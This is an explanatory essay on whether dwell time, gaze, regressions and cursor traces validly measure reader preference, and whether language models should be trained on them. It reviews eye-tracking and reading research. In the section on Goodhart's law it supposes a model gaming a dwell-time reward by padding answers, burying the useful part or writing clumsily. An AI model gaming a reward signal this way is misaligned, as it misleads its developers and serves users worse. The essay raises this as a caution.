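# What Dwell Time, Eye Movements, Hesitation and Cursor Data Measure, and Whether AI Models Should Be Trained on Them

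## The signals, and what it takes to show what they measure

Implicit signals are behavioral or bodily traces that a computer records while someone uses a system, and that the person does not give as a judgment. Examples include looking at a paragraph for eleven seconds, scrolling back up, and letting the cursor rest on a word. Clicking a thumbs-up button doesn't count, because the user is giving a judgment. Search engines and recommender systems have learned from implicit signals, mainly clicks, for more than two decades. Chatbot users click on few things and give even fewer ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. So some researchers now train language models on what people do with their eyes and hands while they read. Whether that makes sense depends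 on what these signals measure.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a fixed-rate mortgage works, gets an answer of 150 words, stays on it for 40 seconds, and at one point goes back to reread a sentence. The log now holds a dwell time (the time a person spends on a page, item or response) of 40 seconds. If an eye tracker was running, it also holds a regression, which is an eye movement back to earlier text. Several explanations fit:

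- The reader prefers this answer. Preference means which of two outputs a person would choose on considering both, so strictly speaking one answer alone on a screen cannot reveal it.
- The reader is satisfied, meaning that they would later judge that the answer met their need. "Later" matters here, since people can enjoy an answer and find out the next day that it was wrong.
- The reader is confused: they have failed, for a moment or for good, to reach an interpretation that makes sense.
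- The sentence was hard. Processing difficulty is the mental work a piece of text demands, and a reader can do that work, understand everything and like the result. (Reading researchers often estimate it from surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the words before it.)
- The reader was paying attention, and nothing more follows. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, 150 words take about 38 seconds anyway.
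- The phone rang.

These can also occur together. A good explanation of a hard subject might produce difficulty, then brief confusion, then satisfaction, all within 40 seconds. The list leaves out engagement, which is how much a system gets used, measured in time, clicks and return visits, because it is a total of behavior and not a state of the reader. A company may want more engagement for its own sake, but that is a different aim from giving people answers they would choose.

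### Recording the signals

Before anyone asks what the rereading meant, there is the matter of whether it happened, and here the instruments differ enormously.

When people read, their eyes jump through the text and pause between jumps, usually for a fraction of a second, to take it in. These pauses are called fixations, and the total reading time for a word is the combined duration of all fixations on it. Laboratory eye trackers light the eye with infrared and follow the pupil and the reflection from the cornea. Prystauka, Altmann and Rothman (2023) report in *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* that the widely used EyeLink system achieves, at best, an accuracy of 0.15 degrees of visual angle and 2,000 samples a second. Typical error is closer to half a degree. An ordinary webcam has no infrared source, so it depends on the light in the room, and it takes about 30 frames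 a second.

An error in degrees means little until it is converted into letters of text. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* (Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues, 2026) uses 20-point Courier New on a desktop monitor 60 centimeters away, which makes each letter about 0.34 degrees wide. The table uses that letter width throughout. Its error for the commercial webcam system Labvanced comes from *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards* (Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues, 2023), and its range for deep-learning models comes from *Deep learning models for webcam eye tracking in online experiments* (2023).

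| Instrument | Average error | Error in letters |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tracker (EyeLink) | about 0.5° | 1.4 |
| Webcam with Labvanced | 1.4° | about 4 |
| Webcam video with deep-learning models | 2.4° to 3.7° | about 7 to 11 |
| Webcam with WebGazer, free browser software | 4.17° | more than 12 |

An error of twelve letters spans about two words, so nobody can tell which word a person was reading. WebGazer is also slow. Prystauka and colleagues describe a test in which it took 400 to 500 milliseconds to detect that a person's gaze had settled, about as long as two fixations.

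Even the better webcam systems distort what readers did. Serrano-Carot and colleagues recorded 42 people with Labvanced and an EyeLink at the same time, using letters more than four times as wide as the one above to help the webcam. Their software extracted 43,796 fixations from the EyeLink data but 32,868 from the webcam data, because it merged neighboring webcam fixations into longer ones. Readers skipped more than half of the target words on first reading according to the webcam data, but only about a fifth according to the EyeLink data.

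Even so, when the team ran the experiment fully online, on participants' own webcams, readers looked longer on average at rare words than at common ones, which is a standard laboratory finding. The team estimated from simulations that 60 participants reading 60 sentences each would be enough to detect that effect four times out of five. I think this result is clearly more encouraging for reading research than for training, because a researcher can average thousands of noisy fixations, whereas a training example usually rests on one person reading one response once.

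The other traces are cheaper to collect. A browser can log the cursor's position to the pixel; Chang and colleagues stored it about every tenth of a second, along with the character underneath. That is precise about the cursor. It is much less precise about the reader, who may have parked the mouse in a corner. Scroll position records which lines were on the screen, so it sets an upper limit on what someone can have read. Timestamps are good to about a millisecond, and the trouble with them lies in choosing the interval, since the 40 seconds between an answer and the next question can include typing and looking out of the window. Response time, from seeing the options to choosing, is the usual measure of hesitation. (Choice researchers often explain it with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds.)

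It is hard to match a response recorded by body sensors to its cause. Scalp electrodes pick up changes within milliseconds, but sweat on the fingers takes a second or more to appear, and by then the reader has moved on to other words.

### Routes into training

In the usual way of training a chatbot on human judgments, people compare two responses, and developers use the choices to build a reward model, a model that scores outputs as people would. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

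P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Developers fit the scores to the recorded choices and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

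*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback as a raw measurement plus a translation, which assigns the measurement to some piece of the system's behavior and turns it into a reward value. The translation is trivial for a button press, but for an implicit signal such as a glance or a pause, somebody has to supply a statistical model, and that model contains every assumption about what the signal means.

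The signal can enter at four places:

- As a label. The developer declares the response with the longer dwell time to be the preferred one, and trains on that pair as if a person had chosen.
- As a weight on a label. The person chooses explicitly, and their response time decides how much the choice counts.
- As an input to a reward model. Chang and colleagues did this: people compared responses while the website logged cursor and gaze, a model learned to predict their choices from the logs, and the predicted preferences then went into DPO.
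- As the reward itself. The developer trains the language model to produce more seconds of dwell time, or fewer regressions.

These uses require different amounts of evidence. As an input, a signal only has to help predict people's actual choices, and a developer can check this on choices held back from training. A signal used as a weight can do only limited harm, because the person's own choice still determines which option training favors. When a signal is used as a label or reward, it replaces the person's judgment, and nothing in the training procedure will reveal it if the signal measures something else. Metz and colleagues also suggest using thinking time as information about what the person knows, which a reward model could take into account when interpreting their other feedback.

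### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests, because they could observe a person's answers on a form but could not directly observe an attribute such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an unobserved attribute a construct and asked what would justify the claim that a test measures it. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the concept its users take it to measure.

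Their example is a made-up test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Someone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. If X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, ambition looks unlikely. The support for the claim comes from a whole set of relations, some present and some absent, that a theory of anxiety would predict.

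The same is true of dwell time. A company that finds that long visits predict return visits can use dwell time to forecast them, but it needs further evidence to call long visits "satisfaction". *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, also recommends separating arguments about the definition from arguments about the instrument. Two people can disagree about dwell time because one of them doubts the log, or because they mean different things by "satisfaction", and better logging won't settle a disagreement about meaning.

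Agreement with other measures of the same concept is one kind of evidence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted that the measures be as different as possible. Two eye trackers giving the same fixation times shows reliability, whereas dwell time agreeing with what readers say a day later about whether the answer helped begins to show validity. It is easy to miss that two measures are not independent. Serrano-Carot and colleagues point out that WebGazer keeps recalibrating itself on the assumption that people look where they move and click the mouse. When its gaze estimates follow the cursor, some of the agreement may therefore come from the software.

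A measure should agree with other measures of the same concept, but it also has to correlate less with measures of different concepts. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, each measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, while the two methods' scores for the same trait never correlated above 0.16. The ratings mostly reflected something about rating itself, probably how much classmates liked the child in general, and very little about courtesy or honesty in particular.

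Reading time, fixations and scrolling all increase with the length of a response, whatever the reader thinks of it. These three measures can therefore agree closely even if none of them reflects preference. A convincing study would measure preference, confusion and difficulty each in several ways, such as by gaze, cursor and questionnaire, and show that measures of the same concept agree more closely than measures of different concepts taken with the same instrument.

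Defenders of implicit signals can fairly reply that explicit judgments are imperfect too. Cronbach and Meehl likewise argued that when a test disagrees with a psychiatrist's rating, the rating is not automatically right. Replacing the human rater with a language model does not solve this problem, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same validity tests to language models used as judges. Cronbach and Meehl also describe how people can come to trust a measure more than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly matched what felt hot, and later trusted it over their own sense of heat. They might conceivably come to trust dwell time or gaze over the thumbs-up button in the same way. But trust in the thermometer was justified because different observers got the same readings, melting points came out constant, and physics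 eventually explained why mercury expands with heat.

A measure should also be stable across tasks and people. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brought these ideas into computing, describes a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching ability rarely changes that much. Its more troubling example, of instability across people, comes from American health care, where some models used predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need when choosing patients for extra care. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less at the same level of need, and in one such model they made up only 18 percent of the patients selected. Dwell time has a similar problem. People reading in a second language take longer over the same text at the same level of interest, so a system that equates time with interest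 will consistently misjudge them, and more data will not help. Wallach and colleagues conclude that users of a measure must examine its validity in each new context.

The last requirement, and the hardest to meet for anything used in training, is that the measure stay valid when it is optimized. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Jacobs and Wallach note that when districts tied teachers' jobs to test-based scores, teachers began to teach to the test. Cronbach and Meehl treat the effect of coaching as a direct check on validity, because a test is a poor measure of intellectual ability if coaching raises a pupil's score but doesn't improve their schoolwork.

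A language model trained to raise dwell time can easily do so by writing longer answers, putting the useful part at the end, or using clumsy sentences that people have to read twice. Each of these weakens any link between dwell time and satisfaction that existed in the original data. A correlation measured before training therefore cannot show that dwell time still indicates satisfaction afterward, and someone has to collect independent judgments again on the trained model's outputs.

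Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Reasoning back from a pause

Most experiments run from cause to effect: make a text confusing and see whether people pause. Training on implicit signals runs the other way, from the pause to the confusion. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, named this reasoning reverse inference and criticized its use in brain scanning, adding that behavioral data face the same limits. Bayes' rule gives the correct form:

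P(confused | pause) = P(pause | confused) × P(confused) / P(pause)

The experiment gives only the first term on the right. The answer also depends on how common confusion is and how often people pause for other reasons.

In an invented example, confused readers of a chatbot's answers make long pauses at a rate of 0.6, interested readers at 0.5 and indifferent readers at 0.2. On an easier topic, 20 percent of readers are confused, 30 percent interested and 50 percent indifferent. The overall rate of long pauses is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.37, and the chance that a long pause comes from a confused reader is 0.12 / 0.37, or 0.32. On a harder topic, the shares are 50, 20 and 30 percent, and that chance rises to 0.30 / 0.46, or 0.65.

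| Reader | Rate of long pauses | Share of long pauses, easier topic | Share of long pauses, harder topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 0.6 | 32% | 65% |
| Interested | 0.5 | 41% | 22% |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 27% | 13% |

People pause in the same way on both topics, but the mix of readers differs, and that alone changes the most likely explanation for a long pause from interest to confusion. A developer who validated "long pause means interest" on the easier topic and then used it as a label everywhere would reward confusing answers on the harder one.

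The pause itself provides little information about confusion, multiplying the odds by only 1.9 on both topics. Poldrack got a similar figure when he used a database of 3,222 brain-imaging comparisons to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region associated with speech, implies that a task involves language. Starting from even odds, the activity raised the probability to only 0.69, multiplying the odds by 2.3. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

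*When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023), a brain-imaging study, calls it too pessimistic to conclude from this critique that all reverse inference is invalid, as some researchers did. That seems right, because weak evidence is still evidence and can be strengthened. It helps to know the situation, such as how hard the topic is for this reader, or to find a more selective signal or combination of signals. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that 70 percent of confused readers go back and reread after a long pause, compared with 30 percent of interested readers and 10 percent of indifferent ones. On the easier topic, the probability that a reader is confused is then 0.60 after a long pause followed by rereading, up from 0.32 for the pause alone.

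## What reading experiments show about fixations and regressions

The rereading rates in the last example were invented, but reading researchers have measured real ones for more than forty years, using laboratory eye trackers and sentences designed to cause a specific kind of difficulty. They have learned a lot about processing difficulty, less about whether a given reader understood, and almost nothing about whether anyone liked what they read.

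### Whether the eyes stay with the thought

In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed the eye-mind assumption: readers keep their eyes on a word for as long as they are processing it. They added that readers interpret each word as far as they can as soon as they reach it. If both ideas held exactly, a list of fixations would be a stopwatch record of thought, word by word. They do hold roughly. People spend longer on long words, rare words, words that introduce a new topic and the last words of sentences. But the exceptions are common:

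- Readers skip words, especially short ones. Inhoff, Kim and Radach (2019), in *Regressions during Reading*, describe an experiment in which people skipped a three-letter word on 687 of 2,167 trials. On 292 of those trials, random letters had filled the word's place until the eyes were past it. Those readers could not have recognized the word in advance, so they had presumably just overshot.
- Readers begin work on the next word before their eyes get there, which researchers call preview.
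- Trouble with one word often shows up as extra time on the following words. This is spillover. Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026), in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, estimate that readers who mentally revise a misreading without looking back put the work off until the next stretch of text about two times in three.
- Minds wander while the eyes keep moving. Paape and colleagues put inattentive reading at 8 to 10 percent of trials, and that was among people who had signed up to do nothing but read.

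Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner, in *E-Z Reader*, describe a model of eye control that accounts for the first three. It assumes that readers attend to one word at a time, and that an early stage of recognizing a word, the "familiarity check", sets off the next eye movement. The steps run like this:

1. The reader attends to a word and the familiarity check begins. It finishes sooner for common words and for words that the context makes likely.
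2. When the check finishes, the brain starts to program an eye movement to the next word. For the first part of this programming, it can still cancel the movement.
3. Meanwhile the reader finishes identifying the word, and only then shifts attention to the next one.
4. Attention usually gets there before the eyes do. If programming takes 150 milliseconds and identification needs only 60 of them, the reader has 90 milliseconds to work on the next word while still looking at the old one. That is preview.
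5. If the next word passes its own familiarity check early enough, the brain cancels the planned movement and aims for the word after it. The reader skips a word.
6. If the first word is hard to identify, attention shifts late and preview shrinks, so the next word takes longer once the eyes land on it. That is one source of spillover.

A later version adds a stage in which the reader fits the word into the sentence, and if that fails, the eyes can go back.

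Nothing in this loop depends on what the reader thinks of the text. The eyes move to the next word when the reader has only partly recognized the current one and hasn't yet worked out how it fits. Opinions may well affect coarser behavior, such as giving up on an answer, but they are much less able to affect a single fixation lasting a quarter of a second.

### Length, frequency and surprisal

Researchers isolate the effect of word frequency by putting a common word and a rare word of the same length in the same place in a sentence, then comparing how long readers look at each word before their eyes first leave it. In experiments that Keith Rayner reviewed in 1998, readers looked at the rare word roughly 30 to 90 milliseconds longer. Word length affects reading time largely by changing the number of fixations. Readers skip many short words but fixate on nearly every word of eight letters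 or more, often more than once.

For predictability, researchers keep the word and change what comes before it. The usual measure is surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. If a language model gives "rates" a probability of 1/2 after "The bank raised its interest ...", the surprisal of "rates" is 1 bit. If "charges" gets 1/32, its surprisal is 5 bits, and a one-in-a-million word such as "penguins" has a surprisal of about 20 bits. In *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of 45 adults reading short Spanish passages, the average word had a surprisal of 4.64 bits, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 25. When the language model could use only the three preceding words, the average rose to 7.48 bits, or about 1 in 180.

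Smith and Levy found in 2013 that reading time grows roughly linearly with surprisal, so a drop in a word's probability from 1/2 to 1/4 adds about as much reading time as a drop from 1/32 to 1/64. Wilcox and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern across eleven languages, and Shain and colleagues (2024) found it in a large collection of datasets gathered by several methods. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that surprisal improved predictions of reading time in all three of its Chinese datasets, with language models of every size tested, although an earlier small study of Chinese had found no effect.

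The effect of surprisal on reading time is well established but tiny. If each bit adds 3 milliseconds per word, which is about the right order of magnitude for first-pass reading, "charges" takes 12 milliseconds longer to read than "rates". Making every word in the 150-word mortgage answer half as probable would add 150 × 3 = 450 milliseconds to a reading time of about 38 seconds. An effect this small nearly disappears in single fixations. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded people reading chatbot answers and found a correlation of only 0.072 between surprisal and fixation duration.

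An n-gram model estimates a word's probability from only the few words before it (one for a bigram model, two for a trigram model). *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the more closely a modern language model's surprisal resembles these estimates, the better it predicts reading time. Resemblance to bigrams mattered most for first-pass time, and resemblance to trigrams for total reading time. Much of what surprisal explains in reading time may therefore reflect very local word sequences, which makes fixation times a less promising way to learn whether an argument is coherent over several paragraphs.

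### Garden paths

Regressions look more promising, because a reader who goes back has interrupted normal reading. The standard way to provoke one is a garden-path sentence, which leads readers to one interpretation and then rules it out. Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, used sentences such as "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him." Most readers first take "a mile" as what Jay jogs. At "seems" they discover it must be the subject of a new clause. The control version has "this seems" after "a mile", so the first interpretation is right.

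Sixteen students read sentences of this kind, without commas, mixed in with 72 unrelated ones. When the sentence contained a longer phrase ("a mile and a half"), readers spent 68 milliseconds per letter on the misleading version as a whole and 50 on the control. On the two words that revealed the structure, they spent 102 milliseconds per letter in the misleading version and 63 in the control. Readers noticed quickly, as their first fixation on those words averaged 301 milliseconds, up from 236 for the fixation just before it. The control sentences showed no such increase.

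Frazier and Rayner also wanted to know where readers look when they go back. Readers might start the sentence again, step backward through it until they find the mistake, or jump straight to the phrase that caused it. Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers typically jump to that phrase, using information from the error to locate it. This is the selective reanalysis hypothesis, which made regressions look like purposeful repairs.

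The trouble at "seems" might instead come entirely from its surprisal, meaning how improbable the word is at that point, with no repair involved. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this explanation so far in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, with 368 readers and 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models. They used ordinary sentences to learn how much each bit of surprisal changes people's eye movements, then applied those rates to garden-path sentences and compared the predictions with what readers did. The table shows the average difference between misleading and control sentences for three types of garden path.

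| Measure | Readers | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the revealing word, if the eyes then move forward | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| Same, for the following word | +16 ms | +12 ms |
| Rate of regressions from the revealing word | +92% | +8% |
| Same, from the following word | +102% | +21% |
| Time to get past the revealing word, if the eyes go back | +313 ms | +29 ms |
| Same, for the following word | +584 ms | +29 ms |

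Surprisal predicts reading times well while people read forward, but poorly once they go back to reread. A better language model is unlikely to fix this, because models with more parameters and training data predicted smaller garden-path effects. The assumption that reading time rises linearly with surprisal doesn't explain the problem either. When Timkey and colleagues compared words with similar surprisal (12 to 15 bits), readers who went back took 802 milliseconds to get past the difficult word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. The researchers infer that rereading reflects a separate process, most likely one that handles errors.

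Paape and colleagues reach a similar view from six earlier experiments, one with eye tracking and five with other methods, such as revealing words one key press at a time. Their statistical model allows for the reader, on any given trial, to be inattentive, to never adopt the wrong analysis of the sentence, to revise it mentally, or to go back. On held-out data, this model improved on a simple baseline by about 9,100 points of log predictive score, compared with 2,200 for a model based on surprisal. Adding surprisal to their model raised the improvement to about 9,450, so prediction also plays some part.

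Adopting the wrong analysis of a sentence slows readers by only an estimated 11 to 18 milliseconds by itself, while mentally revising that analysis slows them by 441 to 494. An average slowdown can therefore come from a mixture of readers who barely paused and readers who stopped for about half a second.

This is the best laboratory support for treating regressions as signs of trouble, but the result is an average. A 92 percent increase means that one regression from the revealing word multiplies the odds that the sentence was the misleading version by about 1.9. That is weak evidence, even in a laboratory where the researchers knew exactly which word to watch.

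### Why else the eyes go back

Roughly 5 to 20 percent of eye movements in ordinary reading go backward, even though garden paths are rare in such text. *The Information Gathering Framework* lists the three usual explanations (overshoot, failure to identify a word, and failure to fit words together) and argues that none of them explains the full range of regressions.

Inhoff and colleagues report that most regressions are short, typically one to three letter spaces within a word or back to its neighbor, and often correct for the eye landing in the wrong place. An eye tracker with an error of four letters cannot reliably detect these movements, let alone distinguish them from regressions caused by comprehension problems. Overshooting a word does not reliably cause a regression. After skipping a word hidden behind random letters, readers moved forward about three times as often as they went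 back. They returned just as often to skipped words they had been able to preview. Readers apparently tolerate a missing word and work it out from the text that follows.

Large regressions, across several words, have more to do with meaning, but people also use them to check something they already understood correctly. *Processing Information During Regressions* (Sturt and Kwon, 2018) describes this possibility and another, that readers may go back only to delay taking in more words while they catch up. Inhoff and colleagues support the second idea by citing experiments in which people sometimes looked back toward text that had already disappeared from the screen.

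Readers slow down and look back more at the end of a sentence, where they are presumably tying its parts together. *Processing Rhythmic Pattern during Chinese Sentence Reading* cites a finding by von der Malsburg and Vasishth that readers regressed from the end of more than half of sentences, whether or not the sentence had misled them. A log of someone reading a chatbot answer would contain such regressions throughout, even if the prose were clear.

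Readers often make no regression when they fail to interpret a sentence correctly. In one experiment that Inhoff and colleagues describe, people read about a midwife who "thought that the birch was successful". They looked back at "birch" about twice as often as at a word that made sense, but the highest rate in any of the experiments was only 32 percent. Rates were similar for garden-path sentences. Readers went back from the point where their first interpretation failed on about 25 percent of trials when the misread phrase was on the same line, and 17 percent when it was on another.

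The strength of a regression as evidence also depends on where it starts. In another experiment, a verb clashed with an earlier noun in some sentences (a house that somebody had "ridden"). Readers went back from the verb on 25 percent of trials when the two clashed and 18 percent when they matched, a ratio of 1.4. They went back from the end of the sentence on 60 percent of trials when the two clashed and 20 percent when they matched, a ratio of 3. A system that records only the total number of regressions in a response loses this information.

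### Whether rereading repairs the misreading

If rereading usually cleared up confusion, a developer could at least treat a regression followed by smooth reading as confusion resolved. Frazier and Rayner's data don't show whether it does. They asked students about roughly one sentence in ten, and the students nearly always answered correctly. But the questions were on arbitrary points, so they would rarely have revealed that a student still believed the misreading that Jay jogs a mile.

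In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) asked readers directly about what they had read. After a sentence like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", people often agree that the man hunted the deer, although the sentence doesn't specify what he hunted. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) found that such misreadings can persist even when readers build the right structure. Some of these answers are reasonable guesses, since a man hunting near a fleeing deer may well be hunting it. Paape and colleagues estimate the probability of such an inference at 23 to 37 percent and count it separately from failure to understand.

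To test whether rereading helps comprehension, Schotter, Tran and Rayner (2014), in *Don’t Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, covered each word as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it. Mikulak's university news release about the study, *Don’t Believe What You Read Only Once*, reports that the 40 students understood less when the words were covered, and that the loss was similar for plain and ambiguous sentences. When they could read normally, they understood about equally well whether or not they had gone back. Schotter's team interprets this as a sign that people go back when they have missed something, and that rereading makes up for it.

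That interpretation is plausible, but the mask did more than prevent rereading. Preview and spillover effects show that readers often move on from a word before they have finished processing it, and the mask hid the word as soon as they moved on. General disruption explains the similar loss on plain sentences at least as well as failed repair of a garden path does.

People take in what they reread. Inhoff and colleagues describe an experiment in which Booth and Weger secretly changed a word, for example from "driver" to "dancer", when a reader's eyes went back to it. Readers who had not looked back at the word later chose the original meaning 70 percent of the time. Those who had looked back chose the replacement's meaning 68 percent of the time. So a second look can change what someone thinks a sentence says, at least when only one word changes.

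Repairing a sentence's structure seems to be much harder. In *Retracing the garden-path* (2024), Christianson, Dempsey and colleagues ran two large eye-tracking experiments in which they hid parts of the sentence during rereading. Readers often misinterpreted the garden-path sentences, and no measure of rereading predicted better comprehension. Their eyes followed the paths that selective reanalysis predicts in only a small percentage of trials. The team concluded that people reread these sentences more to confirm an interpretation than to revise it. *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?* reports similar results from two earlier experiments by the same group, with low accuracy even after rereading.

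This conflict may arise partly because readers who have more trouble reread more. Rereading could therefore help every one of them and still show no correlation with success. Paape and colleagues try to separate the effect of rereading from the difficulty that prompts it, using a model that estimates success only among readers who initially parsed the sentence wrongly. The model puts the chance of recovery at 67 to 74 percent for those who reread and 40 to 43 percent for those who revise mentally. But it overestimates how often people reach the right reading after going back, and underestimates how often they reach the wrong one without going back. Both success rates are therefore probably too high, and the size of the gap is uncertain.

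On balance, rereading probably helps people recover words they missed, but helps less, if at all, when they have misread a sentence's structure. A regression is better evidence that something interrupted the reader than of whether the reader resolved the problem.

### Predicting comprehension from gaze

A developer could train a machine-learning model to predict comprehension from eye movements without first settling what each movement means. In a 2014 study of 39 students by Copeland and colleagues, a neural network used averages such as fixation duration and regression rate to predict whether students would answer a question correctly, and was right 79 to 89 percent of the time. *Using Eye Movements From a “Read-Only” Task to Predict Text Comprehension* (Mézière, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network was this accurate only when students could see the questions before or alongside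 the text. When the questions came afterward and the text was gone, accuracy was 49 percent. *A Discriminative Model for Identifying Readers and Assessing Text Comprehension* (2018) objects more generally that such models may base their predictions on how people search for an answer rather than how they read.

Results also differ on regressions. Mézière and colleagues review a 2018 experiment by Inhoff's group with 50 adults, in which people who made more regressions tended to understand more. They also review 2020 work by Southwell and colleagues that found no significant relation in three datasets of 104 to 147 adults each. In earlier work from 2023, Mézière and colleagues compared three standard comprehension tests and found that a different set of eye measures best predicted each one. Regression rate was among the best predictors for the test that used single sentences, but not for the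 two that used whole passages.

In a 2025 study, 62 adults read nine passages of fiction, some with no further task and some knowing that they would have to retell the story. Eye movements in both conditions helped predict how well people did on the recall task, and similar measures were useful in each. The result without a further task is encouraging because chatbot users don't expect a test either. But the study was designed to estimate how well a person comprehends text in general, while a reward model needs data on whether a particular user understood a particular answer.

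*Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict from a reader's eye movements whether they would answer a comprehension question correctly. The data came from 360 adults who read newspaper articles one paragraph at a time. The paragraphs averaged 109 words, close to the length of a short chatbot answer. After each paragraph, the reader answered one multiple-choice question without being able to see the text. Half of the readers had seen the question before reading the paragraph. The models were tested on readers, articles, or both that were absent from the training data.

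Readers answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly, so a model could score over 80 percent by always predicting a correct answer. Shubi and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on correctly answered questions and its accuracy on incorrectly answered ones, so always making the same prediction scores 50 percent. They also tested a model that got the text and the question but no eye movements, a comparison that, to their knowledge, no earlier study had made.

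| Input to the model | Ordinary reading | Question seen first |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements only (best model) | 52.2 | 52.7 |
| Text only | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| Text and eye movements (best model) | 59.2 | 58.0 |

When the models already had the text, adding eye movements improved the score by half a point in one case and 0.9 in the other. These overall gains came from the best of several models, and neither was statistically significant. Much of the models' success came from learning which questions people get wrong. When the reader was new to the models but the text was not, the text-only model scored 63.1 in ordinary reading and the best model with gaze scored 64.1. When both were new, the gains looked larger, from 55.2 to 57.1 in ordinary reading and from 50.5 to 55.1 when readers had seen the question. However, those figures come from about a tenth of the trials, and the gains were not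 significant either.

Eye movements helped more clearly when the models predicted which of the four answers a person would pick. For readers who had seen the question first, the best model with gaze data raised balanced accuracy from 28.2% to 30.5%, where chance is 25%.

Shubi and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall comes from the models, the data or eye movements themselves. Better models might get more out of the same recordings. But a laboratory tracker made these recordings at 1,000 samples a second, precisely enough to place the gaze on a single character, and a webcam's data would be much less precise. For training, the comparison with the text-only model matters most, because a language model's developer always has the text and gaze is only worth collecting for what it adds.

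### The reader's goal and skill

Chatbot users nearly always have a question in mind, so they are more like the readers who saw the question before reading. Those readers answered more accurately (86.9 percent correct, against 81.2 percent for the others), but most models were worse at predicting their comprehension. Shubi and colleagues suspect that people vary more in how they read when they are looking for specific information. Someone who wants one interest rate may skip most of an answer and be satisfied, but the same skipping by someone trying to learn how mortgages work would suggest boredom or lost patience.

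Readers also differ from each other by a lot. *A Discriminative Model for Identifying Readers and Assessing Text Comprehension* calls these individual differences very large next to the small effects of cognitive processing, which is why eye movements can identify people. Nor do the differences line up neatly with skill. Inhoff and colleagues describe an analysis that sorted readers into three groups:

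| Reading speed | Regressions | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Rare | Relatively high |
| Slower | Relatively frequent | Relatively high |
| Slow | Rare | Low |

Readers who make few regressions may therefore understand a text well or poorly, depending on how fast they read. *Regressive Saccades During Reading* also describes a separate study in which only one group of competent readers relied on frequent regressions, and that group appeared to write the best summaries of what they had read. A system that penalized regressions would give a text a lower score when the most careful readers went back over parts of it.

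Practice doesn't seem to remove these differences between readers. In an experiment by Inhoff and colleagues, going back to a puzzling word always replaced it with one that made sense, yet readers went back no more often in the second half of the session than in the first. Comparing each person with their own usual behavior would remove some of the differences, but it requires many recordings per person and would not correct for goals that change from one question to the next.

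### What nobody asked the readers

Frazier and Rayner, Schotter's team, Timkey and colleagues, and Shubi and colleagues all studied difficulty or comprehension, and none measured preference. In most of these experiments, participants also read text they had not chosen, on subjects they had not asked about, often in single sentences missing a comma that any competent writer would include. A training signal, however, has to distinguish between two fluent answers to a question the reader cares about.

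Readers sometimes enjoy text that is difficult to process, so difficulty is not a reliable sign of dislike. Some jokes are garden-path sentences, and people reread them because working them out is fun. A surprising fact is valuable partly because the reader could not have predicted it, which usually also gives it higher surprisal. These experiments suggest that a model trained to write text that produces short fixations and few regressions would use common words in a predictable order. Many chatbot answers would benefit from some of this, but it would not correct errors in answers that are already easy to read.

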